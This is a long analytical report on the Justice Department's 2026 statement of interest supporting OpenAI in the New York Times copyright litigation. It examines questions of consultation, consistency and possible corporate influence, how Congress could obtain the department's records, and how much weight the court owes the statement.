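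The lawmakers could also reply that advice is useful even from someone who disagrees. If the department had sent the Copyright Office a draft a week before filing, a lawyer there would very likely have asked why the draft left out *Texaco*, the Second Circuit's decision on lost licensing fees. The department could have kept its conclusion and added a paragraph explaining why that decision does not apply to training, which would have given Judge Stein the government's answer to one of the publishers' better arguments. The failure to consult may therefore have hurt OpenAI's side more than the publishers'.

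The defence is weakest for the Patent and Trademark Office, because the department was not fighting its Director in court and cites no report from that office that it wanted to rebut. The office has its own copyright experts, who might well have had comments on the statement's detailed argument about precedent. Blanche could reply that the White House had already stated the administration's view in its National Policy Framework, so an office that answers to the president had nothing to add, but the framework gives only a short policy position on training. The lawmakers would probably learn more by asking why the department left out the Patent and Trademark Office than by asking about the Copyright Office, since Perlmutter's lawsuit already offers a likely explanation for why her office was left out.

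## Whether the administration reversed itself or favoured AI companies

The lawmakers also suggest that the administration reversed its position by filing the statement, and that outside companies may have influenced the statement. The administration's view of the law stayed the same, but it became more willing to argue that view in court. It has also been open about wanting AI companies to win the fair use dispute. So far, no public evidence shows that OpenAI or Microsoft helped with the statement.

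### The copyright passage in the National Policy Framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, is a set of recommendations to Congress. In its third part, on intellectual property, the White House says it believes that training AI models on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but acknowledges that "arguments to the contrary exist" and therefore supports letting the courts resolve the issue. It then asks Congress not to do anything that would affect how the courts decide whether training is fair use.

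The White House also had some proposals for creators. It suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies for payment, without antitrust liability, but said any licensing law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". It also suggested a federal law against unauthorised AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness, and said Congress should keep watching the courts' copyright decisions in case creators needed more protection.

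The U.S. Department of Justice quotes the framework near the start of its statement and accurately describes the proposals for creators, including the condition on licensing. It then cites the framework for the claim that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It drops the words "the Administration believes", which turns an opinion in a policy paper into a statement of law. It also leaves out the White House's acknowledgement of contrary arguments and its support for letting the courts decide. The department limits the claim to training "in and of itself", a qualification that is not in the framework but fits the department's argument that a court should judge training separately from a model's outputs.

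This selective quotation probably won't mislead Judge Stein about the law, because a White House opinion carries little legal weight and the department links to the full text. But the department left out the words the lawmakers rely on. If it had quoted them, it would have had to explain how filing a brief was consistent with leaving the question to the courts.

### Whether the filing was a reversal

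The framework's wording gives the lawmakers some support. After saying that the courts should resolve the issue, the White House writes that "similarly" Congress should take no action that would affect the result. The word suggests that the administration would stay out of the dispute too. Less than six months later, however, the department tried to affect the result by asking a judge to reject every argument that training infringes copyright.

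Blanche could reply that the court is still resolving the issue. An amendment to the Copyright Act would bind Judge Stein and the statement does not, so the White House had a good reason to ask Congress in particular for restraint. The framework consists of recommendations to Congress and contains no promise about what the Justice Department would file. The White House also gave its view of training in the same sentence in which it deferred to the courts, so the department's choice of side should not have surprised anyone who had read the framework.

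Blanche's reading is better. The administration did not reverse itself, because it did not hold a different view of training in March or promise to keep its view out of court. The lawmakers' question about why the department filed is still fair. Defending the filing on social media, Woodward cited only the danger of falling behind foreign adversaries, which worried the administration just as much in March.

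The timing is harder to defend. According to PayAuthors, the news publishers complain that the department filed days before the parties' summary judgment motions, and so without seeing their evidence. The department writes in its closing lines that fair use "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue in each case". If the administration wanted the court to decide on those facts, the department could have waited a few weeks and addressed them. It may have wanted to be heard before the judge settled on an approach, which would be sensible advocacy but seems inconsistent with the deference the White House expressed in March.

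The publishers also argue that the statement departs from the framework because the White House had encouraged licensing. This overstates what the White House recommended, since it only asked Congress to consider making group negotiations easier. The department is more hostile to licence fees than the White House was, but the conflict was already in the framework, which proposed group negotiations even though the White House believed that developers did not need a licence for training. If training is lawful without permission, copyright owners have no training rights to sell, and group negotiations would mostly concern other things, such as access to archives or the use of articles in a chatbot's answers.

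The department ends its argument against market dilution by saying that any "wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" is a question for the people and their elected representatives. The White House had asked Congress to leave fair use alone while the courts were considering it. The two positions are compatible, because Congress could still act after the courts rule, but for now the administration is telling publishers in court to take their policy arguments to Congress while asking Congress to wait.

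### The administration's position before March 2026

The administration's preference for AI developers goes back to its first week. In an executive order of 23 January 2025, which the department quotes in the statement, President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House then asked the public to comment on a planned AI Action Plan. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the White House said in its request that the plan would stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private innovation.

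In its March 2025 comments, OpenAI asked the government to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. It warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost the protection of fair use. The department makes a similar argument about foreign rivals in its statement.

The resemblance is only limited evidence of contact between the department and OpenAI. OpenAI made its comments public, so a department lawyer could have borrowed the argument from them. The argument is also obvious for a government that had already committed itself to AI dominance.

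The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, did not address copyright. President Trump said at its launch that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, cites a report in the entertainment magazine Variety headlined "Trump Rejects Idea of Paying Copyright Holders for AI Training".

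The president's remarks make the framework's deference to the courts look less neutral. They could also explain the statement without any company's involvement, since the department's leaders had known his view for more than a year. Companies could still have had influence earlier, as OpenAI submitted its comments four months before his speech and they may have helped form his view. But answering a public consultation is ordinary lobbying, and the lawmakers are asking specifically whether a company supplied material for a government brief.

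### The signers

The names of three Justice Department officials appear on the statement. Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, is usually described as the department's third-ranking official and supervises both the Civil Division and the Antitrust Division. Brett Shumate heads the Civil Division. Michael Weisbuch, senior counsel to Woodward, signed for the department.

Fischer and Flynn contrasted the statement with the many others that career antitrust attorneys have signed. Career attorneys keep their jobs when a new president takes office, so their signatures can suggest that a filing reflects the department's settled legal view as well as its leaders' wishes.

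The comparison with antitrust lawyers is poor, however. Many well-known statements carry their names because those cases concern antitrust law. Law360's *United States Weighs In As Musk Responds To Delaware's Interest* (2025) reports, for example, that the government's January 2025 statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the proper application of the antitrust laws. The New York case is about copyright, which the Civil Division handles. The Antitrust Division could have contributed to the department's warning about an oligopoly on training, but that warning is a minor part of the statement.

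The statement lists no career lawyers from the Civil Division, including its Commercial Litigation Branch, which usually writes copyright briefs. It also lists no one from the US attorney's office in Manhattan, although an assistant US attorney there signed the first Google Books statement in 2009. The head of the Civil Division is listed, so Woodward's office did not simply bypass the division. But the signature block suggests that the department's leadership took an unusually direct part in the filing.

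This is evidence that the statement was a political priority, which the administration would be unlikely to deny, but we can infer little from it about outside companies. Career lawyers might have declined to sign because they disagreed with the argument, or they might have drafted much of the statement without being named. Woodward might also have kept the work in his own office to finish it before the summary judgment motions.

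### Contacts with the companies

Three public contacts between AI companies and the administration bear on the dispute, but only one concerned a court filing. OpenAI sent comments to the White House in March 2025. Schliep reported that in October 2025 a group backed by large technology companies urged the Justice Department to intervene in copyright suits. On 29 September 2026, four weeks after the department filed its statement, the White House announced a voluntary pact with leading AI companies. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes it as leaving the companies to police themselves. The pact deals with safety and came too late to explain the statement, although the negotiations before it would have given company executives and officials chances to talk.

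The group's request is therefore the best public evidence of influence. The group asked the Justice Department for roughly what the department later did, and the group's backers had an interest in the result. But Fischer does not report any meeting, call or email between OpenAI or Microsoft and the lawyers who worked on the statement.

The text of the statement offers a few clues. The department cites a page on OpenAI's website about a result in geometry and a page on Anthropic's website about protein design as examples of scientific progress. To support the claim that OpenAI has taken steps against reproducing the works in its training data, it cites slide 48 of a presentation in the court record from June 2025. The record had well over a thousand entries by then, so a company lawyer may have directed the department to that slide. A department lawyer could also have found it by reading the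 record, and whoever wrote the statement was following the case closely enough to cite a version of the Times's complaint filed only eleven days earlier.

Other passages look less like the work of OpenAI's lawyers. The department declines to say whether licensing would be feasible, although a developer would want the government to call it impossible. Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, one of the plaintiffs, has called the government's argument muddled because the department complains that licensing is cumbersome but takes no position on whether it could work. The department's concession about chatbots that reconstruct articles does not help OpenAI either. Its denial of government consent protects the Treasury and removes a possible defence for the companies.

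This evidence suggests that someone in the department read the text with the government's interests in mind and that the department did not simply file a company's brief as its own. A company could still have written a draft that government lawyers later edited. The legal argument also has an obvious source outside the industry. Sag writes that much of it follows the principle of non-expressive use, which he and other scholars have defended for well over a decade. A competent lawyer could have written most of the statement using their articles and the 2025 decisions in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

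### Other disputed actions by the department

Fischer and Flynn write that the statement fits the administration's history of supporting AI firms, media allies and people who bring cases against certain news outlets. In 2025 the department filed a statement supporting an antitrust claim by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, against several news organisations. In September 2026 it supported Paramount Skydance against state attorneys general who had sued to stop the company's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Paramount wanted the court to make them post a bond, reportedly of $1.88 billion.

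The reporters also mention two actions by the department that were not statements of interest. In March 2026 the department and the Federal Communications Commission approved a merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna, acting in what the reporters call unusual synchronisation. That month the department also settled its case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster without breaking up the company.

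Waldvogel adds a case that involves AI directly. In June 2026 the department asked a judge in Mississippi to dismiss a suit by the NAACP and several environmental groups against Musk's company xAI over the construction of a data centre. There too it cited the importance of AI to national security. This case makes it more likely that the department favoured the AI industry, but it makes special treatment of OpenAI a less convincing explanation, because Musk was suing OpenAI and a department acting for OpenAI would have had no particular reason to help him.

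The media cases suggest a different motive, hostility to parts of the press. The department's statement partly supports this. It gives the example of the writer who challenged the Times on data centres and water, and adds in a footnote that a Times article "purported to show" that data centres use up water. The footnote says the couple in the article had water problems before the nearby data centre began operating. The article's accuracy has almost no bearing on fair use. But a desire to hurt the Times would not explain everything either, because the department extended its argument to book authors. Paramount and Nexstar also own a lot of copyrighted material, so a broad ruling for OpenAI could cost the administration's media allies money.

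### The request for an inspector general's inquiry

The most detailed allegations of corporate influence on the department are in the April 2026 request for an inspector general's inquiry into antitrust cases. Of the nine lawmakers who made the request, only Balint later signed the copyright letter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Pressure DOJ Watchdog to Probe Antitrust Cases* (2026), the request covers seven cases in which companies got better outcomes after hiring advisers close to the administration or to Pam Bondi, then Attorney General.

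The lawmakers' request (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) asks the inspector general to examine the conduct of officials including Blanche and Woodward. The part about Woodward concerns Hewlett Packard Enterprise's plan to buy its competitor Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The department sued to stop the purchase in January 2025 and settled days before the trial in June. The lawmakers cite a Wall Street Journal report that Woodward presented the settlement terms to Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division. When she asked what would happen if she refused to sign, he reportedly told her that he would fire her deputies. The department soon fired two of them for "insubordination".

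The lawmakers say Live Nation gave $500,000 to the president's inauguration committee and hired two well-connected advisers, Mike Davis and Kellyanne Conway. According to press reports the lawmakers cite, the advisers pushed the department to drop its case against the company, and the president urged his aides to settle it.

These allegations make it reasonable to ask who spoke to Woodward before he signed the OpenAI statement, but they are not evidence that anyone did. The lawmakers who made them are the president's political opponents, many of the details come from press reports, and none of the cases in their letter involves OpenAI or Microsoft.

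The antitrust request had stronger evidence behind it than the copyright objection. Its signers could cite lobbying reports showing that American Express Global Business Travel paid Bondi's former firm $200,000 in the first half of 2025, while the department was suing to block the travel company's purchase of a competitor. The department dropped that suit in July. They could also cite a sworn deposition in which Roger Alford, one of Slater's dismissed deputies, said that Davis had threatened to destroy Slater's job if she did not approve the Hewlett Packard settlement. No comparable payment or witness has come to light in the copyright dispute.

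A statement of interest also gives a company a less certain benefit than a dropped merger case. Companies can usually go ahead with a merger once the department drops its case, though states may still sue. Even with a statement of interest, OpenAI and Microsoft still have to persuade the judge. A company would therefore have less reason to spend heavily to get one, although even a small improvement in its chances would be valuable with millions of works at stake.

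### Evidence that the administration does not simply favour AI companies

The administration has refused AI companies some things they wanted. In autumn 2026 they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow AI development. The administration called the request "moat-digging", business jargon for creating barriers that keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while seeking such an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

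This refusal is good evidence that AI companies cannot get whatever they ask for, but weaker evidence against a policy of helping the industry grow. An administration that wants AI to develop as fast as possible would refuse to let companies coordinate a slowdown and would also oppose licence fees for training data, so the refusal and the OpenAI statement may both come from a preference for speed. In the framework, the White House was more willing to consider an antitrust exemption for copyright owners, which would let them negotiate with AI companies as a group.

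The administration's plans to vet AI models are harder to explain as favouritism. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that the proposal had left the industry "reeling" after it had bet heavily on the president's early hands-off approach. Some in the industry wished for a return to the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. Vetting can delay a company's products, so an administration controlled by the industry would be unlikely to propose it.

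OpenAI also has critics close to the president. The Washington Examiner's *Congress urged to open antitrust investigation into Apple and OpenAI* reports that America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged Congress to investigate OpenAI's partnership with Apple. The group complained that the partnership tied millions of people to a single, politically biased chatbot. It does not speak for the government, but its request suggests that not everyone around the president wants to help OpenAI.

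The department most likely filed because the administration wants American AI companies to develop models quickly and believes, as it had said in March, that training is lawful. The signatures, the president's remarks and the xAI case all fit this explanation. A request from the industry may have brought the New York litigation to the department's attention, or affected when it filed. That would be fairly ordinary influence, and much less serious than letting a litigant write part of a government brief.

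### Which records could settle the matter

The strongest proof of outside drafting would be a company memo or draft brief, dated before 1 September, with distinctive passages that later appeared in the statement. Shared arguments from *Authors Guild v. Google* would be weak evidence, because any lawyer on OpenAI's side would use them. A shared comparison with Joan Didion's typing exercises, or a shared citation to slide 48, would be much harder to explain as a coincidence. The department's successive drafts would then show whether its lawyers copied the passage, rewrote it or had it before the memo arrived.

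Emails and calendars could show a weaker form of influence. If an OpenAI or Microsoft representative asked Woodward to file the statement, and his office began work the next week, the request would look important even if government lawyers wrote every word. The request would matter much less if drafting had started months earlier. Lobbying reports are less informative because they list the agencies and subjects a lobbyist dealt with but usually omit what anyone said.

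The department would find it harder to prove that it had no outside help, since a missing email may only mean that people spoke by telephone. The best evidence would be an internal memo proposing the statement, along with all the drafts and a written account from the three signers of whom they had spoken to. An instruction from the White House would also be evidence against a company having prompted the filing, unless the White House had heard from the company first.

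## How members of Congress can obtain the department's records

The seven House Democrats cannot force the Justice Department to produce records, because they wrote as individual members. Only a chamber of Congress, or a committee acting for it, has that power. Their party takes control of the House in January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas. The department still has strong grounds for withholding drafts of its statement, but weaker grounds for withholding what outside companies sent it.

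### Requests from individual members

For letters like Pingree's, the executive branch usually relies on the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017). The office, which is part of the Justice Department and advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that agencies may answer individual members at their discretion, and that a member's request does not "trigger any obligation to accommodate congressional needs". It described a general policy of giving individual members only what is already public or what anyone could get through a freedom-of-information request. Under that policy, Pingree has no more right to the drafts than any member of the public.

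Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, held up the president's nominee to head the Office of Legal Counsel until the White House promised its "best efforts" to answer all members of Congress, according to Rapallo's *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) later advised that agencies may give individual members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration".

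Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House Oversight Committee, argues that nobody should treat the 2017 opinion as authoritative. He points out that a committee chair's letter isn't enforceable either until someone issues a subpoena. This is a good criticism of the opinion's reasoning, but it doesn't give Pingree a way to force an answer. Feinstein's *Agencies' Responsibilities to Inform Congress* cites a 1994 case in which a judge dismissed an attempt by a committee's senior minority member to get agency documents, because of his "failure to persuade his colleagues to authorize his request".

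Blanche could still reply voluntarily, naming any outside companies in a paragraph and showing Pingree the drafts without making them public. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the Army had given a congressman an internal memo about a dam project in his district. The D.C. Circuit held that the Army could still withhold the memo from everyone else. If Blanche refuses, the seven members cannot appeal to any court or official.

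### Committee requests and subpoenas

The Supreme Court confirmed Congress's power to compel evidence in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a case about the Justice Department. In 1924 a Senate committee investigating Attorney General Harry Daugherty's failure to prosecute corruption summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally refused to come, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress cannot legislate "wisely or effectively in the absence of information" (quoted in Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule*).

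The Court treated the department's performance of its duties as a proper subject of inquiry because Congress can pass laws about those duties. A committee could easily meet that test here, for example by considering a bill that would require the department to consult the Copyright Office before filing in a copyright case. The precedent also helps a committee that wants evidence from OpenAI or Microsoft, because Mally Daugherty was a private citizen. But the ruling came almost three years after he refused to testify, long after his brother had left office.

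A committee normally starts with a letter from its chair. The department accepts that such a letter, unlike Pingree's, obliges it to negotiate. If the talks fail, the committee can issue a subpoena. Many House chairs can issue one alone, and any member can ask the committee to vote for one. Rapallo cites Summer Lee, a Democrat in the minority, who won a vote to subpoena the department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein although the chair opposed her. Balint or Deborah Ross could try the same on the Judiciary Committee before January, but they would need Republican votes.

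The department would probably cite two privileges to withhold the drafts. The deliberative process privilege protects advice and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. The work product privilege protects what lawyers prepare for litigation. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not allow an agency to withhold records from Congress, but the executive branch considers both kinds of material protected by executive privilege, the president's constitutional power to keep some information confidential.

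In the department's view, once the president asserts that privilege, Congress must show that the information is "demonstrably critical" to its work, a standard from a 1974 ruling about President Nixon's tapes. A committee would struggle to show this for an ordinary set of drafts, since the final statement is public. It would have a much better case if it already had evidence that a company had written part of the text.

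If the department ignored a subpoena, the House could vote to hold Blanche in contempt and refer him for prosecution. The referral would go to a US attorney who works for Blanche, so a prosecution is very unlikely. The House could also sue for the records, though this is rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Claims of Executive Privilege* counted only four court cases between Congress and the executive over access to information, two of which were decided on the merits. More have followed, but the two branches have settled most of their disputes by negotiation.

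One of the later lawsuits took about seven years to resolve. In October 2011 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed department records about Operation Fast and Furious, a bungled investigation of gun trafficking. President Obama claimed executive privilege over some of them. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in June 2012 and sued that August. A judge ordered the department to produce many of the records in 2016, and the two sides settled the rest of the case in 2019, four years after Holder left office.

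### The seven-member statute

A 1928 law, now section 2954 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, lets a minority in Congress request records without the majority's help. An executive agency "shall submit any information requested of it" by seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or by five members of its Senate counterpart, on any matter within the committee's jurisdiction. Seven Democrats signed the letter to Blanche, but they don't meet the House threshold because most of them, unlike Khanna, don't sit on the Oversight Committee.

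In 2023 and again in 2025, House Republicans also restricted the law's use by adopting an order that requires the committee's chair to be one of the seven. Just Security doubts that one chamber can change an agency's duty under a statute with such an order, but members who ignore it risk discipline by the House. The order does not bind senators, so five members of the Senate committee could request the drafts now. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, invoked the law in July 2025 to ask for the Epstein files.

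Some agencies comply with these requests, as the State Department did in 2017 when it gave members unredacted emails between former secretaries of state Colin Powell and Hillary Clinton. It is unclear whether members can sue an agency that refuses. The dispute is about standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a personal injury that a court can remedy. Two trial judges decided that only Congress as an institution can enforce the request.

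The fullest test, described in the Levin Center's *Rule of Seven Case*, concerned the Trump Organization's lease of a federal building in Washington for a hotel. Seventeen Democrats on the Oversight Committee sued for the lease records in November 2017. A judge dismissed their suit in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit revived it in December 2020 by two votes to one. In May 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the members dropped it the next month because the Biden administration had given them nearly everything they wanted. The appeals court's decision in their favour was then vacated, so it is no longer binding.

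The members waited more than five years and got the records because the presidency had changed hands. The Biden administration, though sympathetic, also rejected their legal argument. It told the Supreme Court that such suits would replace negotiation between the branches with immediate litigation, according to WSVN's *Supreme Court drops case concerning Trump hotel records*.

Individual members have had more success recently under a different law, which lets them inspect immigration detention centres without notice. A judge restored those visits after the administration restricted them, and on 8 May 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order during the appeal, according to the legal group Democracy Forward. This is somewhat encouraging for members who want to enforce section 2954. But the court was deciding only whether to suspend the order, and entering a building raises fewer questions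 of privilege than requesting a lawyer's drafts.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone, including Pingree, a journalist or the Times, can request the drafts under the Freedom of Information Act. A requester who gets no satisfactory answer can sue, and a federal judge then decides what the department must release. The judge may read the disputed records privately before ruling.

The requester would probably not get the drafts. Exemption 5 of the act covers internal government records that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, and courts have often applied it to drafts. The requester might argue that work-product protection covers only parties to a lawsuit, and that the department is not a party to the OpenAI case. Even if a judge agreed, the deliberative process privilege would cover most of the drafts' contents.

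Messages from outside companies are harder to withhold, and the closest precedent also involves a statement of interest. In 2003 a court ordered Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, to stop using technology that infringed another company's patents, but suspended the order during an appeal. *Hunton & Williams v. United States Department of Justice* (Wilkinson, 2010) recounts that on 10 March 2005 the company's lawyer met several department attorneys, including the head of the intellectual property staff in the Civil Division. He argued that the order would also harm the government, the largest single user of BlackBerry devices, and offered information and draft affidavits. On 8 November the department filed a statement of interest asking the court to wait 90 days.

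Two days after the filing, the department and the company signed an agreement that they had shared a "common interest" since 4 February, more than a month before the March meeting. Allies in a lawsuit use such agreements to exchange confidential material without losing legal privilege. The patent owner's law firm requested the correspondence, but the department withheld about half of it. The firm argued that a private company's messages can never count as internal government records, while the department argued that the agreement protected all of them.

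The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected both positions. It held that the government can protect its exchanges with an ally only once it has agreed to help because it believes that helping serves the public interest. While the department is still "simply considering whether to become involved", the company counts as a lobbyist and its messages get no such protection.

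The D.C. Circuit largely followed this approach in a dispute over Georgia's election law. In *State of Georgia v. United States Department of Justice*, Srinivasan (2025) held that the department could withhold legal work it had shared with voting rights groups under a common-interest agreement. The department and those groups were all suing the state, and the department had decided to sue before the exchanges in question. Srinivasan mentioned friend-of-the-court briefs among the situations where the government needs to coordinate with allies, so the department could try to extend the ruling to a statement of interest.

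An agency can also withhold advice it received from an outside consultant, even an unpaid one, but only if the consultant has no stake of its own in the outcome. The D.C. Circuit (2024) applied that limit in a case about health agencies' messages to members of Congress who were working on healthcare reform. A law professor with no client in the copyright dispute might qualify as a consultant, but OpenAI and Microsoft plainly would not.

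If OpenAI sent Woodward a memo in June 2026 urging him to file, and he decided in July to file, a court following these rulings would probably order the department to release the memo. The department could withhold its lawyers' comments on it. If OpenAI then sent edits to a draft in August, the department could withhold those too, but only by showing that it had agreed to work with OpenAI. The lawmakers would learn much of what they want to know from that admission. In a lawsuit, the department would also normally have to list the records it was withholding, with their dates and authors, so even a requester who lost could learn who had written to whom.

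A request could take years to resolve. Research in Motion's opponents asked the department for records in 2006, and the Fourth Circuit ruled in January 2010 and sent part of the case back to the trial judge. Georgia asked in August 2021 and lost on appeal four years later, although the department had released nearly a thousand pages by then.

### An inspector general's inquiry

The department's inspector general could see the drafts without facing most of these arguments, because the law gives the office access to the department's records. Anyone can ask for an inquiry, as Balint did over antitrust cases in April, but the inspector general decides whether to open one. The Attorney General can stop an inquiry only for limited reasons, such as protecting a continuing investigation or national security, and Congress must be told.

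By law, the inspector general must refer to the Office of Professional Responsibility any allegation about how department lawyers used their authority to litigate or give legal advice. That office reports to the Attorney General. A complaint that Woodward filed a biased brief could well be such an allegation. The inspector general could more easily keep a complaint that an official had accepted a favour from a company.

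The inspector general would also be more likely to describe the drafts in a report than to publish them, but a description can still help Congress. The office took about a year and a half to review Fast and Furious, and its public report was one reason the judge in the House's lawsuit ordered the department to produce records in 2016. The department could hardly claim that disclosure would harm its deliberations, because the report had already revealed much of their substance.

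### The August 2026 opinion on private advisers

On 10 August 2026, three weeks before filing its statement, the department gave the White House a new argument for withholding outside communications. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) that the president can claim privilege over advice from people who do not work for the executive branch. To qualify, a communication must be confidential, concern an official presidential decision, and involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers.

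The office argued that presidents have always needed such advice. Andrew Jackson had his "Kitchen Cabinet" of friends and officials, and Grover Cleveland consulted the banker J.P. Morgan during a gold shortage in 1895. The department had already taken a similar position in 2007 about the dismissal of US attorneys.

Democrats objected at once. Senate Democrats feared the administration could use the opinion to obstruct oversight of the White House, according to Law360's *Dems Say DOJ Opinion Aims To Foil Oversight Of White House*. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Sound the Alarm Over Trump DOJ's Attempt to Block Oversight* (2026) quotes the charge that the president "knows accountability is coming". Their concern is reasonable because an administration that relies heavily on informal advisers could use the opinion to keep a good deal of lobbying secret. But the opinion binds neither Congress nor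 the courts, and the office acknowledged that not everything the president tells a private person is privileged.

The opinion would do little to help the department withhold most of the records the lawmakers requested. An email from Microsoft to Woodward or a trade association's memo to the Civil Division is not a presidential communication. But if an OpenAI executive had privately advised the president to have the department file the statement, the White House could use the opinion to claim privilege over that conversation and over department records that reflected it. The office said that White House counsel had not named a particular adviser or subject, and no public information connects the opinion to the copyright case.

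A committee could avoid some of these difficulties by asking the companies for their own copies. The department might still object, since the D.C. Circuit has recognised that the executive branch can have confidentiality interests in records that a private company holds. That objection would be weak if the record were a message the company had sent on its own initiative to persuade the department.

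### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won the House on 3 November 2026, and control of the House is enough to subpoena the department. Fischer writes that they are preparing to take majority control of Congress, and PBS News' *Trump's Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny* (2026) refers to a "Democratic-led Congress". Control of both chambers would also give them the Senate's committees.

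Robert Garcia of California, the top Democrat on the Oversight Committee, is poised to become its chair, according to Skinner's *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump* (2026). Jamie Raskin of Maryland is the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee and would ordinarily become its chair. Either committee could investigate the statement, but it fits Judiciary's remit better.

At least one signer, Krishnamoorthi, will not be in the new House because he gave up his seat to run for the Senate. Of the others, Balint and Deborah Ross are best placed to seek the records if they stay on the Judiciary Committee. They would need to persuade a Democratic chair that the filing deserves the committee's time, rather than look for Republican votes.

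Obtaining the department's records may be difficult because Garcia already has other plans. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Epstein Files Handling Faces Threat of Public Hearings* (2026) reports that he may subpoena Blanche over the Epstein files. No committee had announced a hearing or subpoena about the copyright statement by 5 December.

The White House is also preparing to resist. After the election Garcia told the administration to "LAWYER UP", and on 9 November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned him that the White House would not be "cowed by unlawful process". A fight over the drafts could easily outlast the new Congress, which ends in January 2029. If the new chairs want an answer while the fair use dispute is still before Judge Stein, they would do better to ask first for the names of outside companies and the messages those companies sent.

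## What weight the statement carries in court

Judge Stein does not have to follow the Justice Department's statement, which is an executive position and not a source of law, as the law firm Revera notes in *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*. Sag describes the filing as a huge victory for OpenAI but adds that the judge "is still free to ignore it". Stein may well rule on fair use before Congress learns how the department wrote the statement.

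Judge Stein must follow the Copyright Act, the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. The department can only try to persuade him, like any amicus. It may have a better chance than usual because he has little precedent directly on point. Stein's ruling will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. But Revera observes that the department's argument is in substance the same as OpenAI's defence. Where the two overlap, the department adds little to OpenAI's own briefs.

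### Loper Bright and Skidmore

From 1984 to 2024, under a rule called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* and told judges to use their independent judgement about what a statute means. It added that "careful attention to the judgment of the Executive Branch" may help them.

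The Supreme Court explained how much weight an agency's view deserves in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises in case of a fire alarm. The official who administered the wage law argued in an amicus brief that the waiting counted as work, except for time spent sleeping and eating. The Court said that judges did not have to adopt such a view but could look to it for guidance. Under this approach, which lawyers call *Skidmore* respect, the view's weight depends on how thoroughly the official considered the question, how good his reasoning was, whether he was consistent, and anything else that gives the view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

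The Second Circuit has twice applied *Skidmore* to reports by the Copyright Office and rejected the office's view. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about a cable company's remote video recorders, the court was not persuaded by the office's account of temporary digital copies. In *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2016), it disagreed with the office about whether a legal protection for websites covers sound recordings made before 1972. Stein could therefore have declined to follow the Register's report on AI training even before *Loper Bright*. The department is right about the law when it cites *Loper Bright* against the Register in footnote 17, but the citation makes little practical difference.

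If a judge must decide for himself what section 107 means, he owes the Attorney General's lawyers no more deference than he owes the Register. The department is not being hypocritical, because it does not ask Stein to defer to it. But since *Loper Bright* rules out deference to either, Stein has to compare the two documents on their merits, and the *Skidmore* considerations mostly favour the Copyright Office. Congress gave the office the job of assisting the courts on copyright, and its report is more thorough than the department's statement.

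The department also had the advantage of writing after *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which the office could not discuss, and it gives more attention to whether market dilution fits the older cases. Courts also tend to respect the executive branch's judgement about national security. Stein would probably accept that AI matters to the armed forces, but that would not help him decide what Congress meant by the "potential market" for a newspaper article.

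Judges are also wary of positions that the government adopts for a particular lawsuit. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's "convenient litigating position." That agency was defending itself, but the Justice Department has no liability at stake in the New York case. The White House had stated the same view of AI training in March, so the department did not invent it for this case.

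### The government's record in fair use cases

In 2020 the government told the Supreme Court that Google's use of Oracle's Java code was not fair use, because Google had used the code for the same purpose as the original and had harmed Oracle's market. The Court ruled for Google, 6–2. In 2022 the government supported the photographer Lynn Goldsmith against the Warhol Foundation, and she won, 7–2.

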